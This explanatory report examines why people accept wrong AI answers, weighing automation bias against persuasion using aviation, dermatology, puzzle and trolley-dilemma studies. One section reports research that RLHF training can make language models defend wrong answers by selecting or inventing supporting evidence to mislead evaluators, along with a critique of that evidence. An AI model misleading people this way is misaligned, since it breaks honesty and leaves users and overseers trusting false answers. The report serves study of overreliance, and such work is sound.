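# Automation bias or persuasion? Why people accept wrong AI answers that come with fluent explanations

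## What automation bias and persuasion mean

Automation bias is the tendency to follow the output of an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing other information. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1990s, largely by studying pilots, who by then worked with computers that raised alarms and recommended actions. Persuasion is a change in belief or choice caused by a message, and social scientists have studied it for nearly a century. Researchers had little reason to connect the two subjects, because an alarm contains no argument. But a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) often gives fluent, confident reasons with its answer. A user who accepts a wrong answer may have failed to check a machine she trusted, or she may have read the reasons and found them convincing. Preventing the next mistake requires knowing which happened, because a reminder to check may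 do little for someone who already checked and was convinced.

### Automation bias

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists who worked with NASA on cockpit automation, defined automation bias in 1996 as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. For example, a pilot may assume that the computer would have raised an alert if something were wrong, because that is quicker than comparing the altimeter with the flight plan. The shortcut leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output although other information contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automated aid gave no alert.

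In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) specify that a person shows automation bias only when contrary evidence is within their reach. For example, a pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction shows automation bias if the instruments visibly disagree with it, but is just unlucky if nothing available contradicts it.

An experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999 was designed to meet this condition. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the method in detail. Eighty undergraduates, one at a time, used a simplified flight simulator whose screen was divided into quarters. In one quarter, they used a joystick to keep a moving target continuously lined up with a symbol for their aircraft. In another, their aircraft moved slowly across a map, and they had to press a button each time it passed a waypoint. A third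 quarter showed gauges, and whenever one entered its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the matching button before the gauge reset itself. For the half of the students who had an automated aid, the last quarter displayed its short messages about events, with instructions for responding to them.

Each student flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes, with 100 events in all. For six of these events the aid displayed nothing, and for six others it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the students who had the aid that it could miss events and give faulty information, but that the other instruments were always accurate. The right policy was therefore clearly to follow the other instruments whenever they contradicted the aid.

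On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The aid also failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without an aid missed 0.18. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives these miss rates as 41% and 3%.

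The figure for missed events is the firmer result because it can be compared with a control group. No such comparison is possible for the 65% figure, since students without the aid saw no directives to obey. The aid also helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it, so the harm was concentrated in the few cases where the aid failed.

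The students didn't think the aid was infallible either. They guessed that its directives were right about 82% of the time (the true figure was 94%), yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Students who followed more of the wrong directives also tended to agree more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility (a correlation of 0.66). Their agreement was measured by a questionnaire that 39 people filled in after the flights, so it may partly be a justification after the fact.

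The most influential explanation of why people skip even a quick check comes from Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. As Okumura (2026) summarises it in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, they explained automation bias by how people divide their limited attention. Checking an aid competes with the person's other tasks. If the aid is usually right, checking it seems the safest task to drop, and people drop it more often when they are busy. Parasuraman and Manzey also held that too much trust in the system draws attention away from the instruments.

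The account fits the flight simulator task, in which students had to attend to the joystick constantly. It fits one of Skitka's results less well. If the students with the aid had shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have steered better than the students without it, but Skitka found no significant difference in steering.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, where the person never consults the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where the person is aware of the evidence and follows the aid anyway. The 1999 experiment recorded button presses but not where the students were looking, so its 65% may well include both forms. A lapse of attention explains the weak form, but it less easily explains why a student would see the gauge in its normal range and still press the button.

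### Persuasion

Communication researchers treat persuasion as one kind of social influence among several, and they usually define it by what it excludes. In *Persuasion*, Miller and Levine describe it as intentional communication that excludes force and achieves "private acceptance". LibreTexts' *Introduction to Persuasion* lists the five features that the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe considers essential: the attempt succeeds, the persuader intends it, the other person is free to choose, the influence works through communication, and that person's mental state changes.

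The exclusions matter in practice because a patient's record can show that a doctor agreed with an AI when it hadn't persuaded her. Suppose she can't close the record in the hospital's software until she enters the diagnosis the AI proposed. She enters it because she has no choice, so this isn't persuasion. Suppose instead that she is free to enter any diagnosis and picks the AI's because her supervisor expects it, even though she thinks it is wrong. She has complied without private acceptance.

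Researchers have begun to apply this vocabulary to AI systems. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) adopts the standard view that persuasion is intentional and non-coercive and works through symbols, typically language. It then examines what happens when the explanations attached to an AI's output are more or less persuasive. Whether persuasion requires intention is disputed, and the question is awkward for software. From here on, "persuasion" means only that a message changes a belief or choice, whether or not anyone intended it.

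Persuasion in this sense can use good or bad arguments and lead to true or false conclusions. A message can persuade through its argument quality, meaning how well the stated reasons support the conclusion when someone thinks them through. It can also persuade through its surface features, meaning its length, fluency, tone and expressed confidence. Persuaders have long used flowery and exaggerated wording, which adds nothing to the argument.

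### What changed with language models

The aid in the 1999 experiment displayed a message such as an instruction to press a button. For years, the AI systems in this kind of research gave similarly simple output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, observe that the studies of AI-assisted decisions that multiplied around 2020 typically used models that predict a label, such as whether a loan will default, which participants then accepted or rejected. A language model asked to choose between two options may recommend one, argue for both, or decline to choose, and its arguments and expressed confidence can vary while the recommendation stays the same. Its prose often has the marks of expertise, such as citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that fabricated content is written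 as fluently as fact. Okumura adds that one system gives advice on every subject in the same voice, so a user who could spot its errors about tax law may be unable to spot them about skin disease.

In the example used throughout this report, a woman without medical training shows an AI system a photo of a harmless mole, and the system wrongly answers "melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer. In one version, she sees only that word and a confidence figure. In the other, the word comes with a one-paragraph explanation that goes through the mole's shape, colours and border and describes each as worrying.

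The case is adapted from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which members of the public were asked to tell melanomas from ordinary moles in photographs. One photo showed a dysplastic nevus, a mole that looks irregular but is not cancer. An image classifier had wrongly labelled it melanoma, and a language model then wrote an explanation based on that label, including the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a real warning sign that physicians look for. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations in their study rarely contained invented clinical signs, but often relied on signs that were only partly present or hard to make out. The weak point in such an explanation is the inference from an irregular mole to cancer, which a layperson would have trouble spotting.

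Suppose the woman accepts the verdict. She could have reached the same answer in three ways. She may have barely read the paragraph and reasoned that the system has seen more moles than she has. That would be deference, accepting an answer because of who or what gave it. She may instead have accepted it because the paragraph sounded confident, like a dermatologist. Or she may have read that the mole's halves do not match, checked the photo, seen that they do not, and drawn the conclusion herself.

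The last of them is hard to fit to the 1996 definition, because she did seek further information. She looked at the photo, as the students in the simulator should have looked at their gauges, but she had learned from the explanation what to look for and what it meant, so looking confirmed the error. Anybody with a few minutes of training can check an answer against a gauge, but checking one against a photo of a mole requires knowing how lopsided harmless moles can be. It is doubtful that she had contrary evidence within reach at all.

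Current usage tends to ignore the distinction between automation bias and persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", and applies the term to AI-assisted decisions in general, including medical diagnosis. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies under a similar definition. To be included, a study only had to deal with automation bias or "over-reliance behavior". The mole study has been described in both terms. Xu and colleagues call their lay participants' behaviour automation bias, while the university's page about the study is titled *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

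This report therefore uses the neutral term "overreliance" for accepting wrong AI output, whatever the cause. Automation bias is one possible cause, and persuasion is another. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance more broadly, as adopting a system's output when it is wrong or delegating to the system when one should not. They stress that it is a behaviour, not a feeling or an attitude.

### Two measures

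Since overreliance is a behaviour, researchers can count it. Wrong-advice acceptance is the share of cases in which a person adopts an AI answer that is wrong. On its own it is a poor guide, because a person who rejects everything scores a perfect zero. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) accordingly sets overreliance beside under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice, and takes the goal to be that people can tell the two sorts of advice apart and act on the difference. Discernment puts a number on that ability:

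discernment = acceptance rate for right AI answers − acceptance rate for wrong AI answers

Suppose the woman judges 40 photos, each showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole, and the AI is right about 30 and wrong about 10. The numbers below are invented.

| What she sees | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong-advice acceptance | Discernment | Photos she gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
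| Bare answer | 24 of 30 (80%) | 4 of 10 | 40% | 40 points | 30 of 40 |
| Answer with explanation | 27 of 30 (90%) | 6 of 10 | 60% | 30 points | 31 of 40 |
| Bare answer with a stern warning | 18 of 30 (60%) | 2 of 10 | 20% | 40 points | 26 of 40 |

The explanation makes her worse at telling good advice from bad, even though she gets one more photo right than with the bare answer. She accepts more of all the AI's advice, which raises her accuracy because the AI is usually right, so the explanation looks like a success if accuracy is the only measure. Accepting more advice would stop helping if the AI got worse, or if its wrong answers were the ones that did the most harm. The stern warning halves her acceptance of wrong advice, but her discernment stays the same. She has become harder to convince of anything, and she gets four fewer photos right than she did without the warning.

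Real data also show that people can be good at resisting wrong advice but poor at accepting correct advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) scores the two abilities separately, using cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both. In a dermatology task, professionals who started with the right answer resisted the AI's wrong answer at an average rate of 0.85. When they started with a wrong answer, they accepted the AI's correction at an average rate of only 0.10. Non-experts in an art task resisted wrong answers less often (0.67) but accepted corrections more often (0.31).

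Those scores require people to give a first answer before they see the AI's. Plain acceptance rates don't, so they include agreement that the AI didn't cause. A woman who was already sure that her mole was a melanoma will agree with an AI that wrongly says so, and she will be counted as having accepted its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the usual solution, the "switch fraction", which is how often people abandon their own recorded first judgement for the AI's. Where a first answer is impractical, a comparison group that sees the same photos without any AI shows how many people would have said "melanoma" anyway.

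## Deciding what would count as deference and what as persuasion

Counting how many people accept a wrong answer doesn't show why they accepted it, even when the count excludes people who already believed it. The woman with the mole gives the same answer whether she trusted the system, liked how the paragraph sounded or followed its reasoning. These causes differ in what would have changed her mind. Nobody can rerun her decision, so researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the advice and compare how many in each group accept it. These comparisons show how much each cause contributes in a group, but seldom why a particular person accepted the answer.

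### Five questions about the mole

The simplest test is whether people would accept the AI's answer without the explanation. If people who see only "melanoma" and a confidence figure accept the diagnosis as often as people who also read an explanation, the explanation made no difference, and deference is the more likely cause. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions about science, logic and probability. Some participants saw only a line such as "The correct answer is: A", attributed to an AI assistant. Others discussed the question with the assistant for up to five minutes, and these conversations were substantially more persuasive.

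To test whether she would have accepted worse reasons, a researcher could keep the paragraph's length and confident tone but substitute irrelevant reasons, for example that the mole is brown and sits on her arm. If just as many people accept the verdict, acceptance doesn't depend on the quality of the argument. They may have relied on the system's reputation, or on the tone and length of the text, which persuasion researchers call cues. Or they may have tried to follow the argument and failed. A layperson who doesn't know that most harmless moles are brown can think hard about a bad reason and still believe it.

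Researchers can also present the same paragraph as the work of a dermatologist, a medical student or a chatbot. Because the wording is identical, large differences in acceptance point to deference. Jones and colleagues found that participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers only 65%. But the human advisers wrote their own messages, so the AI's advantage may have come from its text rather than its name.

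Suppose she learns the next day that the system mislabels half of all harmless moles. She has no reason left for her belief if she relied only on the system's word. But if she saw for herself that the halves of the mole don't match, she still has that observation and may keep her belief.

Finally, persuasion may depend on whether anyone intended to change her belief. No experiment on her can settle this, because it depends on the people who built and instructed the system. Jones and colleagues intended a change, since they told their model to argue for an assigned answer. In the mole example, the system only had to explain a label.

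| What changes | If she deferred | If the style persuaded her | If the argument persuaded her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paragraph disappears | She still accepts | She is less likely to accept | She is less likely to accept |
| The reasons get worse, but tone and length stay the same | She still accepts | She still accepts | She is less likely to accept, if she can spot the weakness |
| The same paragraph carries a less trusted name | She is less likely to accept | Little changes | Little changes |
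| She later learns that the system is unreliable | She gives up the belief | Unclear, because the tone may have worked as a sign of expertise | She keeps much of the belief |
| Someone turns out to have meant to convince her | No bearing | It now counts as persuasion even on the strict definition | It now counts as persuasion even on the strict definition |

### When the answers conflict

The answers can conflict even for one person. Suppose she would have accepted the wrong answer "melanoma" without an explanation, but she did read the explanation, compared it with the photo and found the reasoning sound. Removing the explanation would have changed nothing, which suggests deference, but discrediting the system afterwards would also change little, which suggests persuasion. Both are true because she had two grounds for accepting the answer and either was enough, so a remedy aimed at only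 one would not correct her mistake.

In the mole study, Xu and colleagues had 623 laypeople judge 12 photos each, and the AI was wrong about two. On those two photos, a verdict with only a confidence figure lowered people's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points, and a verdict with a language model's explanation lowered it by 21.1. There were only two possible answers, so each point of lost accuracy is a point of added agreement with the wrong verdict. Most of the drop occurred even without an explanation, which points to deference. The drop was larger with an explanation, which points to persuasion, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The study's statistical model, which adjusts for participants' backgrounds, estimates it at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

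If the text persuaded people, better explanations should have persuaded them more. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness, and lay participants tended to trust the language model's explanations whatever their quality. Their advantage over heat maps and similar photos was more noticeable among low-quality explanations, at least when the AI was right. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the study, that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. So the text made a difference, but apparently not because its reasons were strong. Xu and colleagues didn't vary the name on the explanation or discredit the AI afterwards, so their study can't answer two of the five questions. They call the effect automation bias, deference and "narrative persuasion".

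### The case for automation bias

Mosier and Skitka's definition depends on the search that a person omits, not on the form of the aid's output. If a cockpit aid displays "climb" with the reason "because the aircraft is too low", a pilot who reads the reason but never looks at the altimeter has skipped the same check as a pilot who saw only the instruction. An explanation cannot serve as a check on the aid, because the aid itself produced it. Even the woman's look at the photo hardly counts as an independent check, since she looked for what the system had told her to find.

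Okumura applies the term to language models in this sense, and says fluent text matters because it makes the advice seem more credible. Similarly, Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the mole study, says in Zewe's article that both AI and the methods for explaining it can trigger automation bias.

This position is useful in practice because it directs attention to what would have exposed the error. But its definition doesn't cover a user who compares the AI's argument with a dermatology textbook, weighs the two and wrongly sides with the AI, because she has omitted nothing. It also fits badly when the user had no contrary evidence within reach, as may have been the case with the mole.

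### The case for persuasion, and the question of intention

Adding an explanation to a verdict does not change the system, its name or the available checks. If acceptance then rises, the explanation caused the increase. This is persuasion, which means changing a belief through a message. Orson Xu, who led the mole study, told Columbia DBMI that people with little experience may treat the AI's explanation as evidence for its answer.

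Taken literally, the argument would make every case of automation bias a case of persuasion, because the bare word "melanoma" and a cockpit alarm are also messages. A sensible restriction is to count as persuasion only the effect that the supporting text adds to that of the verdict alone. In the mole study, this added effect accounts for the smaller part of the harm.

Another objection is that O'Keefe's definition of persuasion requires an intention, and a model that merely explains its answer isn't trying to persuade anyone. A faulty thermometer that shows a fever changes a parent's belief, but nobody would say it persuaded the parent. Xu and colleagues concede that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone, but that still falls short of an intention to convince.

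The usual reply is that training can select for convincing text without anybody wanting it, and that no comparable process shaped the thermometer. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Raters have limited time, so they sometimes approve a wrong answer because it looks right. Training then reinforces whatever made it look right.

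Researchers had already suggested in theory that training on human feedback could make a model's wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on people. In one task, evaluators saw the model's choice and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but evaluators accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. In a programming task, acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. Wen and colleagues concluded from the evaluators' comments that the trained model defended wrong answers by picking out or inventing supporting evidence.

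These numbers have not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The reply therefore still works as an argument about incentives, but the 2024 experiments are poor evidence of how strong the effect is.

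Intention matters more to developers than to the woman with the mole. If training selects for convincing errors, developers have a reason to change what they reward. Her belief needs the same correction whether or not anyone meant to produce it.

### The case for something new: cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) argue that existing terms do not adequately describe what happens when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, letting it replace their own intuition and deliberation. They call this "cognitive surrender". They see automation bias as particular errors of omission and commission, and surrender as a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating and treat the AI's judgement as their own. They also distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, the strategic use of a tool for part of a task. Nave explains in a Wharton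 Executive Education article (2026) that someone who uses a calculator hands over the arithmetic but stays in charge of the reasoning.

Their three experiments used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) could consult it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short rationale.

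The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right, a gain of about 25 points, and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, a loss of about 14. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so their discernment was only 13 points. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. This rise is the best evidence for the new concept, because people who knew they were relying on an unreliable machine should have become less confident.

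The second experiment had 485 participants, some of whom had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy but didn't reliably change how selectively people followed the chatbot. The third had 450 participants, some of whom earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. Shaw and Nave pooled the experiments with a small extra online sample, giving 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time.

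That figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway, and the group without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who already thought "10 cents" and then saw the chatbot give the same answer didn't give up a better one. The 14-point loss is a safer measure because it comes from a comparison with people who had no chatbot. But it is an average that includes puzzles on which people never asked the chatbot. If the chatbot had no effect on those, the loss on the puzzles where people did ask would be about 27 points.

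A more basic objection is that Shaw and Nave infer surrender from the final answer. They classify a person who follows wrong advice as having surrendered, and one who rejects it and solves the puzzle as having offloaded, even though the second person solved it themselves. A participant who worked carefully through the chatbot's rationale and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered. Because the wrong answers always came with a rationale, the study did not measure how many people would have accepted a wrong answer without one.

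Shaw and Nave's partial response is that if people deferred simply because they thought the chatbot was accurate, feedback on errors should have weakened the habit. Feedback and rewards together did weaken it, but people still followed most of the wrong advice. But persuasive rationales could also produce this result, because people who know the chatbot has erred before may still miss the flaw in its next argument.

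The phenomenon also may not need a separate name. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar term, but it describes fluent AI interfaces as "inducing severe automation bias", so its concept of surrender includes automation bias. Shaw and Nave found a large effect on accuracy and a worrying one on confidence, but their experiments don't establish a distinct mental process.

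### The case for a mixture

Anyone choosing a remedy may do better to estimate how much deference and persuasion each contribute than to attribute the whole effect to one of them. In the mole study, the verdict alone caused a loss about 70% as large as the verdict with an explanation did. That suggests starting with people's readiness to accept the machine's answer without reasons. Researchers could then vary the reasons and the tone separately to estimate how much each contributes to the rest.

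These shares don't fully separate deference from persuasion, because the two can interact. A fluent explanation can make the system seem more expert and so increase deference. Someone who would have accepted the verdict alone falls in the bare-verdict share, even if the argument also convinced her. The comparison does estimate how much overreliance would remain if designers removed the explanation, an estimate they can act on.

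Without such comparisons, even a large effect is hard to interpret. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked whether people who give in to an AI's argument are offloading a difficult judgement or being persuaded. They gave 56 younger and 74 older adults two moral dilemmas about saving five people from a runaway trolley, first by diverting it towards one person and then by pushing a man off a footbridge. Participants judged each dilemma, read aloud a ChatGPT counterargument to their judgement and judged again. About 32% reversed their judgement in the first dilemma and 37% in the second. Older adults reversed more often, though the difference was not statistically significant, and those who reversed in the footbridge dilemma scored lower on most of the cognitive tests.

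That last result would fit offloading and difficulty in finding a rebuttal equally well. Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between offloading, conformity, undue persuasion and a reasonable change of mind. They had no group that heard the same argument from a human.

One of their findings does bear on deference. General trust in AI didn't predict who reversed, whereas in Shaw and Nave's experiments people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Differences between the tasks could explain this. A puzzle has a correct answer that a machine might well get right and that a participant can copy without reading the rationale, while a moral dilemma has no agreed answer, and Tamura's participants had to read the argument aloud. The balance between deference and persuasion probably shifts with the task, so the share of each measured on photos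 of moles is a poor guide to how people respond to moral advice.

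## Measuring what the bare answer does and what the text adds

Researchers can separate the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by comparing three randomly assigned groups. One group works without AI, one sees the bare answer, and one sees the same answer with supporting text. Two recent studies come close to this design, and the text accounts for about 64% of the AI's harmful influence in one and about 31% in the other.

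### How to calculate the shares

The calculation uses only cases in which the AI is wrong. Let A0, A1 and A2 be the error rates without AI, with the bare answer and with the text. Strictly, each is the percentage of people who give the same wrong answer as the AI, which matters when there are more than two possible answers. Then:

bare-answer share = (A1 − A0) / (A2 − A0)

text share = (A2 − A1) / (A2 − A0)

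The two shares add up to 100%.

In an invented example, 100 laypeople see only the photo of the harmless mole, and 30 call it melanoma. Of another 100 who also see the AI's bare answer, 45 call it melanoma, and of a third 100 who see the answer with its explanation, 52 do. The AI accounts for 22 of those 52 errors, because 30 people would have made the mistake without it. The bare answer accounts for 15 of the 22 (68%) and the text for the other 7 (32%). A researcher who left out the group without AI would see only that the text raised errors from 45 to 52, and couldn't tell whether those 7 errors were most of the AI's influence or a small part of it.

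### A wrong answer against a confident belief

Jones and colleagues compared a bare answer with a conversation in the third of their four experiments. Their 420 participants, all psychology students, first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was about a person in a canoe on a swimming pool who takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it in the water. Does the water level go up or down? (It goes down.)

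The students then got AI advice on five of the questions and answered them again. On the first four, the AI was always right for some students and always wrong for the others. The main test was the fifth question, which the student had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. On this question, the AI always backed the wrong answer.

Of the students who saw only a one-line hint with the wrong answer, 17% switched to it, compared with 42% of those who could chat with the AI.

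No group answered the question a second time without advice, so A0 has to come from a formula. Jones and colleagues assumed that someone with confidence c in an answer would switch by chance with probability (1 − c)/2. A person who is certain never switches, and one with no confidence at all switches half the time. For the fifth question this gives an average of about 2.8%, so:

text share = (42 − 17) / (42 − 2.8) = 64%

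With about 200 students in each arm, sampling error alone means the text share could be anywhere from roughly 50% to 78%. The baseline adds some uncertainty too, because the formula assumes that stated confidence is accurate, although 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The text share would be 78% if 10% of the students would have switched on a second look, and 60% if none would have.

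The arms also differed in ways unrelated to reasons. The instructions called the one-line message "a hint from an experimental AI assistant", while students in the conversation arm read only that they would talk to "an advisor". The word "experimental" may have made some people less willing to follow the hint, which would inflate the text share. But the model also dropped its assigned answer in about 8% of this experiment's conversations, mostly on the fifth question, while the printed hint stayed fixed. A model that kept to its answer more consistently would probably have produced a higher text share.

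### How track record and feedback changed the result

Half of the design varied what students knew about the AI by the fifth question. Some learned the correct answer after each question and others didn't. The table gives the percentage who switched to the wrong answer, and the text shares use the same 2.8% baseline.

| AI's first four answers | Students learned the correct answers | Hint | Conversation | Text share |
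|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Yes | 25% | 67% | 65% |
| All wrong | Yes | 6% | 21% | 82% |
| All right | No | 19% | 38% | 54% |
| All wrong | No | 16% | 48% | 71% |

The 82% means little, because neither 6% nor 21% was significantly above chance, and dividing by a small and uncertain effect makes the share unstable. The raw percentages are more useful. A bad record sharply reduced the AI's influence when students knew the correct answers, with or without a conversation. When they didn't know them, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row influenced them about as much as one that had always been right.

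The first two experiments found the same pattern when the final question was one the student was unsure about. Neither tested answers without explanations, so they can't show how much of the effect came from the text. In the first experiment, 123 students were told the correct answers as they went along. On the final question, 95% accepted the AI's answer if the AI had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong, against a chance baseline of 40%. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the three rates were 90%, 88% and 89%.

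The students who got feedback rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most of them still followed it. They also couldn't tell whether it was making honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers, so people with more at stake might have followed the adviser less often.

### Human and AI advisers

In the fourth experiment, some people got advice from another participant instead of an AI. Jones and colleagues recruited 263 decision-makers online, all of whom learned the correct answers as they went along. On the final question, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 90% of the people it advised, and an AI that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, so a good record made little difference for them.

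The AI was already ahead of the human advisers on the first question, at 83% against 50%, before either had a track record. The instructions didn't say whether the adviser was a human or an AI, but 94% of people who talked to the AI guessed correctly, so deference to a machine could still explain its lead. People with a human adviser guessed at chance level, and those who wrongly took the human for an AI were persuaded about as often as the rest. This isn't a clean test, because people weren't randomly assigned their beliefs about the adviser, but it gives no sign that believing the adviser was an AI was enough to make the advice more convincing.

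The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. The human advisers often knew too little to defend even a correct answer. One possible explanation for the result is that they gained credibility when feedback showed they were right, but lost it because of their explanations.

Text can also help people, but a text share cannot capture this because it covers only wrong answers. In the third experiment, among students without feedback who disagreed with the AI on one of the first four questions, 81% came to agree with it after a conversation when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With one-line hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Discernment was therefore 33 points with a conversation and slightly negative with a hint. People can reject an argument for a false claim when it conflicts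 with something they know, but a bare answer gives them no argument to test. However, the benefit depended on people already being confident in their first answer. Across all four experiments, the advantage of true claims over false ones was about 17 points among people who were 90% confident and about 1 point among those who were 50% confident.

### A wrong label on a photograph

In the mole study by Xu and colleagues, lay participants first read a short guide to the warning signs of melanoma, then judged photos with one of four kinds of AI output: a label with a confidence figure, the label with a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the classifier, the label with similar photos, or the label with text from a language model. The participants' unaided answers provide A0. The table shows how much their accuracy changed with the AI, in percentage points.

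| What came with the label | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The text accounts for (21.1 − 14.6) / 21.1, or 31%, of the damage. The heat maps and similar photos are a useful check because they also put more on the screen and make the system look more capable. Heat maps added only 0.7 points to the damage and similar photos 2.4, compared with 6.5 for the text.

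The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its published abstract, listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*, gives the same samples and main conclusion as the preprint. Xu, quoted by Columbia DBMI, describes the published results for explained verdicts as a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%, which also match the preprint. The 14.6-point loss with a bare label and the finer breakdowns below come from the preprint.

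The 31% figure for the text's share is not very secure. The preprint directly compares text with the bare label on wrong verdicts, adjusting for participants' backgrounds, and estimates that the text does 6.2 points of extra damage. The 95% confidence interval runs from 13.7 points of damage to 1.3 points of benefit, so the text's share could be anything from zero to about half.

The study's other estimate, 4.8 points with an interval that excludes zero, probably measures the text's extra benefit when the AI was right. That benefit is exactly 4.8 points (13.4 minus 8.6), and the other values in the same analysis also closely match the results for right verdicts. The estimate therefore doesn't settle whether text made wrong verdicts more harmful, although Xu and colleagues present it as evidence of that harm.

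There is better evidence that the text made people follow the AI more in general. Movement towards right verdicts and movement towards wrong ones add up to 34.5 points with the text and 23.2 with the bare label, a difference of 11.3 points (interval 1.0 to 21.6). Discernment fell by similar amounts, 6.0 points with the bare label and 7.7 with the text.

Because the AI was right about ten of the 12 photos, the explained verdicts still raised laypeople's overall accuracy by 7.7 points, more than any other format. The co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi also says in Zewe's article that people did better overall because the model was very good. Given the gains and losses in the table, explained verdicts would start to lower laypeople's overall accuracy once the AI was wrong about 39% of the photos. DHInsights (2026), a health-technology outlet, took the study to suggest that adding explanations might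 do more harm than good in some situations, but for these laypeople that would have required a much worse classifier.

### Weak explanations and strong ones

When the AI was right, people did better with text than with heat maps or similar photos mainly when the three dermatologists had rated the explanations poorly. For those explanations, people who read text did about 11 points better than those who saw heat maps and about 9 points better than those who saw similar photos. The format made no clear difference among highly rated explanations.

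The pattern reversed when the AI's verdict was wrong. Highly rated text then reduced people's accuracy by 12.0 points more than highly rated heat maps did. For poorly rated text, the gap was 4.6 points, which could easily be chance. An explanation of a wrong diagnosis could still be rated highly because the dermatologists judged how accurately it described the photo and how useful it was for a diagnosis. For example, a correct remark that a harmless mole is lopsided could score well and still mislead. These subgroups are small because each participant saw only two wrong verdicts, and the study compared text with heat maps without directly testing good text against bad.

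### Physicians and laypeople

In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming, in free text, up to three possible diagnoses for photos of skin diseases. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's advice raised this by 21.5 points on average. The bare prediction helped most (25.8 points in the study's statistical model) and the text helped least (17.7), though that difference may also be chance. Wrong advice did not measurably lower the physicians' accuracy in any format, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors.

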